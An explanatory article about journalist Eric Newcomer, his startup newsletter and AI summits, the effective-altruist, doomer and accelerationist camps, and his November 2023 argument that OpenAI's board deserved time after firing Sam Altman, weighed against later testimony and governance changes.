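# Eric Newcomer on effective altruists, AI doomers and accelerationists

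## Who is Eric Newcomer, and what were the camps in the AI dispute of 2023?

Eric Newcomer is an American journalist who covers startups and the venture capitalists who invest in them. Since October 2020 he has run a newsletter, also called Newcomer, whose readers include many of the investors and founders he writes about. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Newcomer published an article asking those readers to give the board time. Many commentators explained the firing as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted caution with AI, and accelerationists, who wanted speed.

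### Career

Newcomer graduated from Harvard in 2012 with a degree in philosophy, according to the "about" page of his newsletter, also called Newcomer. He was laid off from his first full-time job, covering city hall for the Washington Examiner. Jessica Lessin, who had left the Wall Street Journal to start a technology publication, then invited him to join it, which he described as luck in a post for his newsletter's fourth anniversary. He became the first employee of what is now The Information. In 2014 he moved to Bloomberg, where he covered startups and venture capital for about six years and made his name with scoops about Uber, including a video of its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, arguing with a driver.

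Owens's late 2024 profile, *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business*, attributes Newcomer's departure from Bloomberg partly to a disagreement over how much opinion to include in his work. Editors kept asking for less, and he wanted more. On his newsletter's fifth anniversary in October 2025, Newcomer repeated his original promise to readers, "me saying what I actually believe", but conceded that this had become harder now that other people write under his last name. That difficulty doesn't affect the article on OpenAI's board, which was published before the newsletter's second reporter, Madeline Renbarger, joined in January 2024.

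The anniversary posts also contain Newcomer's fullest descriptions of his own outlook. In 2024 he called the newsletter "expressly pro-capitalism, pro-tech". A year later he described his politics as pro-startup, anti-corruption, pro-democracy and moderately liberal, and said he aspired to be neither an optimist nor a pessimist. He did not place himself in any of the AI camps.

### Who pays for the newsletter

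A subscription costs $199 a year or $19 a month. In October 2025 Newcomer counted more than 100,000 free subscribers and more than 2,700 paying ones, and expected over $3 million in revenue and about $1 million in profit that year. Those are the latest public revenue figures. The Newcomer home page now lists over 106,000 subscribers in total. In 2023, the year of the OpenAI crisis, the business made $712,000 in profit on $1.6 million in revenue.

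Most of the revenue comes from events. Owens put their share at 75% or more in 2024, and the 2025 figures are consistent with this, since 2,700 subscriptions at the annual price come to roughly $540,000, less than a fifth of the total. Sponsors buy packages that combine a presence at events with mentions in the newsletter and podcast. Oracle, HP and Samsung have been regular sponsors, and venture firms such as Kleiner Perkins and Index Ventures have sponsored events and hosted dinners around them.

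The people Newcomer reports on are largely the people who pay him, and he is open about this. "Everything has been oriented around my sources (our customers)," he wrote in 2024. In 2025 he listed small personal investments in a handful of startups, including Substack, which hosts the newsletter, and Volley, which makes voice-controlled games and co-hosts his AI conference. He defends himself by saying that he works with so many venture firms that he owes no single one very much. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that he favours one firm over another, but it is less convincing as an answer to the worry that he might share the outlook of venture investors as a class. In November 2023 those investors largely wanted Altman back, so asking for patience with the board was, if anything, bad for Newcomer's business.

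### The Cerebral Valley AI summits

The main event is the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a one-day conference named after a nickname for Hayes Valley, a San Francisco neighbourhood full of AI startups. Newcomer hosts it with Max Child and James Wilsterman, the founders of Volley. The first, on 30 March 2023, took six weeks to plan and drew about 200 people to Volley's office. It became well known because the chief executives of Databricks, a data company, and MosaicML, an AI startup, met at the speakers' dinner, and Databricks later bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion.

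The summits now take place twice a year, with a spring or summer edition in London, and attendance is by application. Newcomer told Owens that the conference's value lay in who was in the room, and ticket prices reflect this by varying with the type of attendee. Renbarger (2026), in *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*, listed tickets for the eighth summit, on 12 November 2026, at $1,299, with rates of $199 for founders and $2,999 for people selling professional services.

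Anthropic has been on the summit's programme from the start. The company, which makes the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI employees and has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. Its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at the first summit, in a session available as Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, followed in November 2024, when Newcomer interviewed him and released the conversation as a podcast. Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, appeared in November 2025, as Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* records. Dario Amodei was also scheduled to speak in November 2026. According to Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak*, Anthropic was worth about $5 billion when Daniela Amodei spoke and is worth nearly a trillion now.

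The sponsor lists give little support to the suspicion that all this gave Newcomer a reason to favor Anthropic and oppose OpenAI's chief executive. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears among the sponsors announced for the first summit or the eighth, and one backer of the first was M12, the venture fund of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Newcomer also had access to people at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who later fired Altman, spoke at the first summit. Altman dropped in on the speakers' dinner for the second, which took place on 16 November 2023, the day before the firing. Newcomer (2023) reports in *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2* that he overheard a startup chief executive there say, more or less, "I don't want to compare him to Taylor Swift but—".

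### Effective altruists, doomers and accelerationists

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some members prioritize preventing catastrophe from AI, while others work on global poverty or the treatment of farm animals. Members use the name for themselves, but by late 2023 opponents were also using it loosely and with hostility for people who wanted to restrain AI companies. The label was damaging at the time because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and the movement's most famous donor, of fraud at the start of that November.

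An *AI doomer* is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. The label is informal and often hostile. Most people who use it find the fear absurd or harmful, though some of the people it describes have adopted it as a joke. A more neutral term for the worry is *existential risk*, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

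An *accelerationist* holds that AI should advance as fast as possible. Supporters chose this name, and many put *e/acc*, short for "effective accelerationism", next to their own names on social media. The phrase plays on "effective altruism", so the movement defined itself against effective altruism from the beginning. Critics use the word more broadly, for anyone in a hurry to release AI products.

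These names describe different kinds of things rather than positions on one scale. Effective altruism is a view about how to do good, and an effective altruist who spends their career on malaria may have no opinion about AI. "Doomer" refers to a forecast about AI, which a person can hold without any interest in effective altruism. Several founders of AI companies say they fear the technology they build.

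Many speakers at Newcomer's own AI summits fit the labels badly. The first summit came shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit* describes the argument that followed. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator, had signed the letter and told the audience that more advanced models could be an "existential threat" to society. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of Databricks, thought it was too late to pause. He also saw a danger, since he expected AI to make malicious people, like everyone else, 10 to 100 times more effective. His remedy was to build AI tools for defence, because other countries would continue development regardless.

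Views at the November summit varied more widely. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was not particularly worried about existential risk. Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded the AI company Inflection with Hoffman, was worried enough to have written a book of warnings. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, doubted that AI would cause society-ending problems, which sounds like an accelerationist's view. But he opposed open publication of important AI research because China could benefit from it, while many accelerationists consider openness almost sacred. In Newcomer's account, the strongest advocate for caution was Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk with close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky wanted firm red lines that would make companies halt work on a model once its abilities exceeded their power to contain it. He comes closest of the four to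 the popular picture of an effective altruist, yet he asked for a conditional stop rather than an end to AI development.

The labels are still in use, but they now apply to new people. Fortune (2025) wrote of techno-optimists and accelerationists, and of a "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp", with Dario Amodei set against Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. By September 2026, the camps had shifted again. Amodei called for a slowdown at the frontier of AI development, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that two of his chief rivals supported the call. Much of the public had cast one of them, Altman, as the accelerationists' hero in 2023.

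### OpenAI's board and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) described their solution, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times the sum they invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

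The nonprofit board kept control of OpenAI, and its duty was to the mission. Investors and employees signed papers, with a large purple box at the start, accepting that the mission came first even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. An ordinary startup board answers to shareholders, who can usually replace it, but OpenAI's shareholders had agreed in writing that they could not expect this.

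OpenAI removed the caps when it adopted a new structure in October 2025. Under that structure, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors hold ordinary stock whose value can rise without limit. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board and owned 26% of the company at the time of the change.

The board had changed a good deal between 2019 and the crisis. Hoffman and Karnofsky, who disagreed about AI risk at Newcomer's summit, had both been directors in 2019, and Khosla's firm was an early investor. Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* counts six directors just before the firing:

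- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Greg Brockman, its president and the chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI. Four votes made a majority, so the three outsiders could remove Altman only if an insider joined them, and Sutskever did. D'Angelo was in an odd position because his company, Quora, was building Poe, which gave users access to language models from several companies. In March, Newcomer had asked him from the audience what would happen to Poe if OpenAI dominated the field. D'Angelo replied that he would not be building Poe if he expected that.

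The crisis itself took less than two weeks, and the decisive part of it five days:

- **17 November 2023 (Friday):** The board fires Altman and removes Brockman as chairman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- **By 21 November:** The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- **21 November (Tuesday), late:** Altman wins reinstatement. A new board takes shape under Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* relates.
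- **29 November:** OpenAI makes the return official, in a blog post by Altman that Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported.

OpenAI (2023) said it fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example, and they did not accuse him of building AI too fast. When Toner resigned at the end of the month, she wrote in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and was not motivated by a wish to slow OpenAI's work.

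## Why did Newcomer ask readers to give OpenAI's board time?

OpenAI had asked the public to trust it because a nonprofit board could check its chief executive, and now the board had tried to check him. Newcomer did not know whether the directors were right about Altman. He thought hardly anyone outside the boardroom knew, and that a weekend was too short to find out.

Newcomer made this case in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, an article from Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the board fired Altman. The date is inferred from his wording and from a blog post by the technologist Ben Werdmuller (2023). Newcomer mentions "Friday's coup" and writes that Altman's return had seemed imminent "yesterday". Werdmuller recommended the article on Monday morning and noted that Newcomer had written it before the overnight news that Altman was moving to Microsoft.

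By that Sunday, OpenAI employees were posting heart emojis in support of Altman, and dozens of people had visited his house in San Francisco. The chief executives of Airbnb and Coinbase had backed him. Ron Conway, a veteran investor, compared the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Newcomer expected his article to make him unpopular in much of Silicon Valley. The blogger Werdmuller called the article nuanced and intelligent, and the blogger at Pixel Envy praised it as the most careful interpretation of the weekend so far. There is no public record of how the investors among Newcomer's subscribers reacted.

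### The argument

Newcomer started with Altman's promises. Altman had told Congress, "We are governed by a nonprofit," and described a charter that committed OpenAI to spreading the benefits of AI and making it safe. In a February 2023 blog post, which The Quantum Record quotes, Altman went further, writing that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interests and could even let OpenAI cancel its equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Newcomer argued that OpenAI had used the board to protect its reputation, so it could hardly object when the board used its power.

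He then argued that such a board ought to be able to frustrate investors, unlike what he called the "toady" board of a for-profit company. Others agreed. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued in Fortune (2023) on the same Sunday that everything the for-profit company did was supposed to serve the nonprofit. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery had worried about OpenAI's nonprofit status, but in a post excerpted in Michael Tsai's *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), he concluded that the directors were doing their job if they believed Altman was not building AI that benefits humanity.

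All of this supports the board's right to fire Altman, but it leaves open whether the directors had good grounds. On that question Newcomer relied on anonymous sources, who told him that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and believed they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what he said. Outside directors learn about a company largely from its chief executive. If they stop believing his reports, they can no longer supervise him, even if no single falsehood would justify firing him.

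Finally, Newcomer argued that the possibility of existential risk, which Sutskever seemed to take seriously, made any breakdown of trust more dangerous. Newcomer did not claim that Altman had built anything dangerous, and a reader who thought catastrophe very unlikely could still accept the rest of the argument.

Newcomer's conclusion went further than these premises allow. He wrote that nobody knew enough to push the board into a hasty decision, which is a reason to wait for more facts. But his last sentence asked for time so that the board and Altman's critics could describe a future for OpenAI "without putting Altman back in charge". This left out the possibility that the facts would clear Altman.

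### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Later testimony supported two of Newcomer's guesses. He had doubted that the board was relying on "any one single skeleton" and suspected that the decision had been "stewing for a while". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent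 a year gathering proof* (2026), he had compiled a 52-page document for the board on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying".

McCauley's testimony is very close to what Newcomer's sources had told him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, in a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The known examples vary in seriousness. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Microsoft had begun offering an early form of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. Altman did not mention this in many hours of briefing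 the board, and McCauley heard of it from an employee as she left the meeting. The board also discovered that Altman had once promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them asked him to, which gave him a second, private board. Other complaints were smaller, such as offering the same job to two people. Farrow and Marantz found no conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of incidents that a reader might dismiss individually.

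Altman disputes this portrayal. Under oath, he called himself honest and trustworthy. He said he had "misunderstandings" with the board but had not been trying to deceive it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation without ruling on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

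Most of the accusers also have something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Sutskever now runs a competing company. They may even be the same people who spoke to Newcomer in 2023, in which case their testimony repeats his evidence rather than confirming it. Sutskever's document is harder to dismiss because he wrote it before the firing, when nobody yet needed to justify it. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher outside the board who had worked for Altman for two years, wrote during the crisis that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, in a post that Tsai quotes.

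Newcomer was right about what the directors believed. They had reasons to distrust Altman, and their distrust began before the crisis, though it is still disputed whether he deliberately deceived them.

OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers, from the new board, would oversee a review of the events surrounding the firing, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. It said the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The summary is good evidence for Newcomer's reading, but an important limit is that OpenAI never released a full report. Farrow and Marantz found that the reviewers had reported orally. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing, but a person with direct knowledge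 called this claim a lie.

### The three precedents

Newcomer wrote that these directors were "not the first people to question Altman's integrity", and offered three earlier breaks as evidence.

Newcomer's best argument for giving the board time was that Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had been worried enough about OpenAI's approach to leave. He asked what, or who, had worried them. At the time this was mostly insinuation, since people can leave over strategy without thinking that anyone lied.

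Farrow and Marantz later supplied details from Amodei's notes. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company might one day stop competing with another developer and help it instead. Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, which undercut the clause. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei now runs OpenAI's chief rival, but his notes concern the same complaint the directors made.

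In June 2021, Newcomer had himself reported on Altman's exit from Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman ran before OpenAI. Altman had gone from president to chairman to adviser to no role at all, with little notice in the press. The last change surfaced in a Wikipedia edit by the incubator's communications director, who told Newcomer that Y Combinator had fully intended to make Altman an adviser but that the plan "never moved forward". On the day OpenAI's board fired Altman, Newcomer added that a source had told him Y Combinator asked Altman to leave because he was "too absentee".

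Within days the Washington Post reported, citing three people, that Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove Altman from the incubator. Graham disputed this in May 2024, writing that Y Combinator had not fired Altman or wanted him to leave, but had told him to choose between running the incubator and running OpenAI. Altman also says he was not fired, though Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker investigation, mentions reports that partners tried to push him out.

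Graham's version contradicts the word "fired" more than it contradicts Newcomer, whose source had said Altman was absent. But absence is a poor precedent for dishonesty. Newcomer's parallels were that Altman had outside ventures, invested aggressively alongside the incubator, wanted rapid expansion and became the face of the institution. At OpenAI he was reportedly discussing a hardware company with the investor Masayoshi Son and the designer Jony Ive, and raising billions for a chip business. These facts suggest ambition and divided attention, which a board might reasonably worry about, but they don't show that Altman misled anyone.

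The break with Musk is the weakest evidence. Newcomer only reminded readers, in one sentence, that it had happened. Testimony in 2026 suggested a struggle for control in which Altman was not obviously the one at fault. Sutskever, hardly an ally of Altman by then, said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive". Altman testified that Musk had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who is generally scathing about Altman, found Altman's account of the dispute more accurate than Musk's.

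### What Newcomer held against the board

Newcomer criticized the directors too. He wrote that they had "bungled the public communication", had not given particularly specific grievances and needed to explain themselves better. He also described Altman as a talented recruiter whom many employees and investors adored. Altman had taken OpenAI to a potential valuation of $86 billion under a structure that capped investors' returns.

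If anything, Newcomer was too gentle with the board. The directors had Sutskever's document and published none of it. Sutskever explained the firing to staff by saying that Altman had given two people the same project and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee, according to a report that Tsai excerpts. Employees found these reasons absurd. Executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Even Shear, the board's choice as interim chief, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

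The board also failed to use the support it had. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and Fortune (2025) noted reports that both had questioned Altman's suitability. Yet within two days Murati was working to bring him back. If she and Sutskever had explained their concerns to the staff together on the Friday, employees would at least have had something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

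Newcomer also missed part of the story. The New York Times reported that week that Altman, before he was fired, had tried to push Toner off the board over a research paper he considered critical of OpenAI. The attempt fits the complaint that he resisted oversight, but it also gave at least one director a personal reason to want him gone. Readers deciding how much patience the board deserved would have wanted to know that.

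### Would waiting have destroyed OpenAI?

The best argument against the article is that OpenAI could not wait. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab, and more than 600 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow unless the board resigned. Salesforce was offering to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher. Employees also had money at risk, because the company had been about to let them sell shares at a valuation above $80 billion. Tsai quoted two analysts who put key employees' stakes at more than $10 million each.

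On this view, giving the board time would have defeated its own purpose, because the staff would have gone to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them, and the directors would have kept control of an empty company. Some people who cared about safety reasoned this way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to be less devoted to safety. Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

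Before the letter existed, Newcomer had warned that Altman might leave with the staff, and that the board's poor strategy could then give him "more unilateral authority over the future of AI" at another company. Newcomer called that a possible "major setback for unique structures to control AI companies". But he did not explain how the board could wait without causing it.

Newcomer's argument implies that if a threat of mass resignation can reverse a firing, the board never had the power that Altman had described to Congress. Giving in would save the company but lose that safeguard. Toner went much further. When executives told the directors that their actions could destroy OpenAI, she replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tsai excerpts. That is a defensible reading of the charter, since a charity that exists to make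 AI safe has no duty to survive in all circumstances. But it had no hope of persuading 700 people to stay, and the staff quoted the idea against the board in their letter, as Columbia Journalism Review reported.

The critics are right about the timetable. The board held out for two more days after Newcomer's article, appointing Shear instead of taking Altman back, and still gave the public no reasons. More time would have helped only if the directors had been willing to use it to explain themselves. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* later asked whether it would have mattered if people had known the reasons at the time. It might have mattered to the public Newcomer was addressing, but probably less to employees, who had far more to lose and whose threat to leave decided the outcome.

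### What happened to the nonprofit's control

Newcomer feared that Altman would gain power by leaving, but he gained it by coming back. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and in March 2024 Altman rejoined it along with three new directors. Mowshowitz judged him "firmly back in control", but noted that the new directors had no known strong ties to him and might not side with him in another crisis.

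Altman himself said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own kind. Lawyers raised the podcast at the trial, California Insider reported.

The nonprofit has kept its legal power over OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit therefore appoints the company's board, but according to Farrow and Marantz, all but one of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to supervise. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder for investor returns and that another dramatic firing was unlikely.

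The charity has since become very rich. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer valued its stake at about $200 billion and asked David Schizer what part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert hired by Musk's side, had testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value to Microsoft and others in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. He replied that it could have had more money if its board had done its duty, The Mendocino Voice reported. But this wealth does not give the board the power to overrule Altman and the investors, and Newcomer's article was about whether it had that power.

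## Did Newcomer see a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists?

Newcomer did not describe the OpenAI crisis as a fight between camps. In his November 2023 article, he mentioned existential risk once and never used the terms effective altruist, doomer or accelerationist. He identified Helen Toner by her research center at Georgetown and Tasha McCauley as a technology entrepreneur, and left out both women's links to effective altruism.

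His explanation relied on Altman's character and on the number of seats. He wrote that Altman seemed to have "an almost insatiable appetite to increase his own power and influence". He also repeated a story that Altman's private skeptics liked to tell. In it, Altman led a failed startup, won Paul Graham's admiration, inherited Y Combinator from him and used the job to become rich and famous, so nobody could tell whether the talent was Altman's or the incubator's. OpenAI's success had quieted these skeptics, and Newcomer wondered whether they had given in too quickly.

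The seats matter because three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. Newcomer observed that this gave the remaining directors more voting power, though he didn't work out the numbers. With those three the board had nine members, so the four directors who acted against Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. That helps explain why the firing came when it did, whatever anyone on the board believed about AI.

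### The ideological explanation

Others, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in his posts, explained the same events by ideology. The Free Press claimed that nearly all the employees who threatened to quit were e/acc, and Semafor reported on a backlash against effective altruism. On the Monday after the firing, Fortune (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, and linked both to effective altruism, though it called OpenAI's case more complicated. A month later, in the podcast episode *Helen versus Sam*, Sandelson (2023) presented effective altruism as the force behind both the firing and the rehiring, and said the movement had spent half a billion dollars trying to steer AI.

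Toner and McCauley clearly had links to effective altruism. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, both had worked in the movement, and Sandelson reports that Toner calls herself an effective altruist. The three departures also fit this explanation. In Platformer's account, the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and by November it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side. People with ties to effective altruism held at least two of the nine seats before the departures and at least two of the six afterward.

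The best evidence for the ideological explanation came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that effective altruism had been an issue in the board's politics for months, especially after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Shortly before the firing, OpenAI executives discussed Toner in a workplace chat channel. They treated effective altruism as the real problem and wanted OpenAI to end its association with it. Sutskever, whose vote decided the matter, saw the discussion. So some of the people around Altman did see a conflict between camps.

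It is less clear how Sutskever saw that discussion. He might have seen it as an attack on people who shared his fears about AI, or equally as executives looking for a way to get rid of a director who was supposed to supervise them. He and others later described that complaint about oversight under oath. His document for the board was about lying, and he had doubted Altman long before that discussion.

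The ideological explanation also does not easily account for the votes. Fortune named only Toner and McCauley as having ties to effective altruism and was unsure about Sutskever, and two directors were too few to fire anyone. The fourth vote came from D'Angelo, who ran a company that sold access to AI models.

The claim about the staff is even weaker, because signing the letter threatening to leave does not show what an employee thought about the pace of AI. Rosie Campbell signed out of concern for safety, and colleagues with shares to sell would have wanted Altman back whatever they thought of accelerationism.

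The evidence better fits a weaker version of the ideological explanation, in which the directors acted because they distrusted Altman, but their beliefs about AI lowered the amount of distrust they would accept. A director who thinks AI could end in catastrophe has reason to tolerate less dishonesty from the person building it. Newcomer makes roughly this point in his one sentence on existential risk. Oddly, he makes it about Sutskever, whose ties to the movement were the least certain, and not about Toner or McCauley.

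Beliefs about AI probably explain the days after the firing better than the firing itself. Most startup directors would give way once nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Toner could consider letting the company be destroyed because she thought its mission might survive the destruction, or even require it.

Newcomer was therefore right to put trust and oversight first, but he should have mentioned the links. Platformer covered them in one sentence, in the same passage that described each director's job. Leaving them out also made his case less persuasive, since readers who learned of the links elsewhere that week could suspect him of protecting the board. He gave no reason for the omission. He almost certainly knew about the camps, because Holden Karnofsky had argued for red lines at Newcomer's own summit a few days earlier.

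### Newcomer's own remarks about the camps

Newcomer's recorded remarks about the camps are few, and most are asides. The earliest come from his podcast, then called Dead Cat. In November 2021, according to the episode notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Newcomer Pod*, he took "the techno-optimist point of view" on Facebook's metaverse plans, while his co-hosts were baffled that anyone would want to spend time in virtual reality. His remarks were about that technology, and he made them two years before Andreessen used "techno-optimist" for a manifesto.

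Newcomer's October 2022 episode *Roko's Basilisk (w/Nathan Benaich)* is named after a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Newcomer wrote, as a joke, that he paid "homage to the AI overlords" and cheered for the triumph of general AI. His guest, the investor Nathan Benaich, thought talk of general AI was a bit of a distraction. Thirteen months later, after ChatGPT had come out, Newcomer asked readers to think for more than a weekend about who should lead them to artificial general intelligence. His tone had changed a great deal, but the earlier joke is poor evidence that he ever held the opposite view.

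Newcomer came closest to a verdict on accelerationism in November 2023. At that month's summit, he asked Reid Hoffman about Andreessen's manifesto. In the episode notes, written in the first person, Newcomer said that the manifesto "denigrates the very idea of government oversight". The word "denigrates" suggests disapproval. Hoffman also called himself a techno-optimist, but thought it "kind of dumb" to think that major technologies have no bad side effects. Hoffman supported 95% to 98% of President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered reporting, monitoring and adversarial testing of models.

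Other guests were harsher about worries over AI. Vinod Khosla called existential risk "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do, though he took biological and cyber risks seriously. Naveen Rao, the founder of MosaicML, argued that cost alone would rule out existential risks for a long time, and that people should focus on disinformation and robot safety. Ali Ghodsi called proposals to limit open-source models "horrible, horrendous". It's unclear from the notes whether Newcomer agreed with any of them.

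The same caution applies to Dario Amodei's criticism of Andreessen at Newcomer's summit in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Amodei attacked Andreessen's argument that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. Amodei replied that a brain is "just math" too, and so is the whole universe, so by that logic nobody should have feared Hitler. Newcomer's *Listen to Anthropic's Dario Amodei from Cerebral Valley* lists Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, among the speakers at the same event. Newcomer gave both sides a stage without saying which he favored.

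He has left even less on record about regulation. In an October 2024 episode, he and Madeline Renbarger spent about five minutes on California's fights over AI rules, after six minutes on power struggles and departures at OpenAI. My Podcast Data lists the topics and running times but doesn't report any conclusion. In a January 2025 episode about how the technology elite was responding to the new Trump administration, they argued that business leaders should keep to ethical norms.

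Newcomer has made no known statement on effective altruism at OpenAI or Anthropic, and he does not seem to have published any odds of an AI catastrophe. The recent episodes listed by Newcomer don't name any of the three camps in their titles. One of them, *OF COURSE, Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI*, concerns the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and a prominent critic of AI doomers. It focuses on his investments rather than his opinions.

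That choice is typical of Newcomer, who was interested in who controls a company well before the OpenAI crisis. He explained in 2021 that his podcast, Dead Cat, was named after text messages in which Andreessen coached Mark Zuckerberg on persuading Facebook's board to let him keep control of the company even if he sold shares. Given that interest, Newcomer was likely to see Altman's firing as another story about founders and boards.

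The newsletter has a small connection to effective altruism, though not to its work on AI. In December 2025 it was matching readers' donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty and has long been popular with effective altruists. Many people who have never heard of the movement also support GiveDirectly, so the matching is very weak evidence of what Newcomer thinks of AI.

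### How the newsletter presents AI risk to investors

Newcomer's readers invest in AI companies, and his coverage often treats those companies as bets. On 14 November 2023, three days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, he and his summit co-hosts released an episode in which each drafted five AI startups, aiming for the highest combined valuation in five years. In his article the following Sunday, he counted OpenAI's valuation in Altman's favor but did not treat it as settling who should run the company.

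In that article, Newcomer treats AI risk mainly as a problem of governance. The danger to the public makes the problem more serious, but he doesn't say what a catastrophe would look like or how likely it is. An investor who thought the idea absurd, as Khosla did, would have found nothing in the article to change their mind.

By October 2024 the question had become whether OpenAI was a good investment. Newcomer and Jon McNeill, a former Tesla and Lyft executive, spent almost ten minutes on the "bear case" for the company, the argument that it would disappoint its investors. My Podcast Data lists the episode under a title describing the hosts as bullish on AI but apprehensive about OpenAI. That is an ordinary combination of views for an investor, though it doesn't fit on a scale from doomer to accelerationist.

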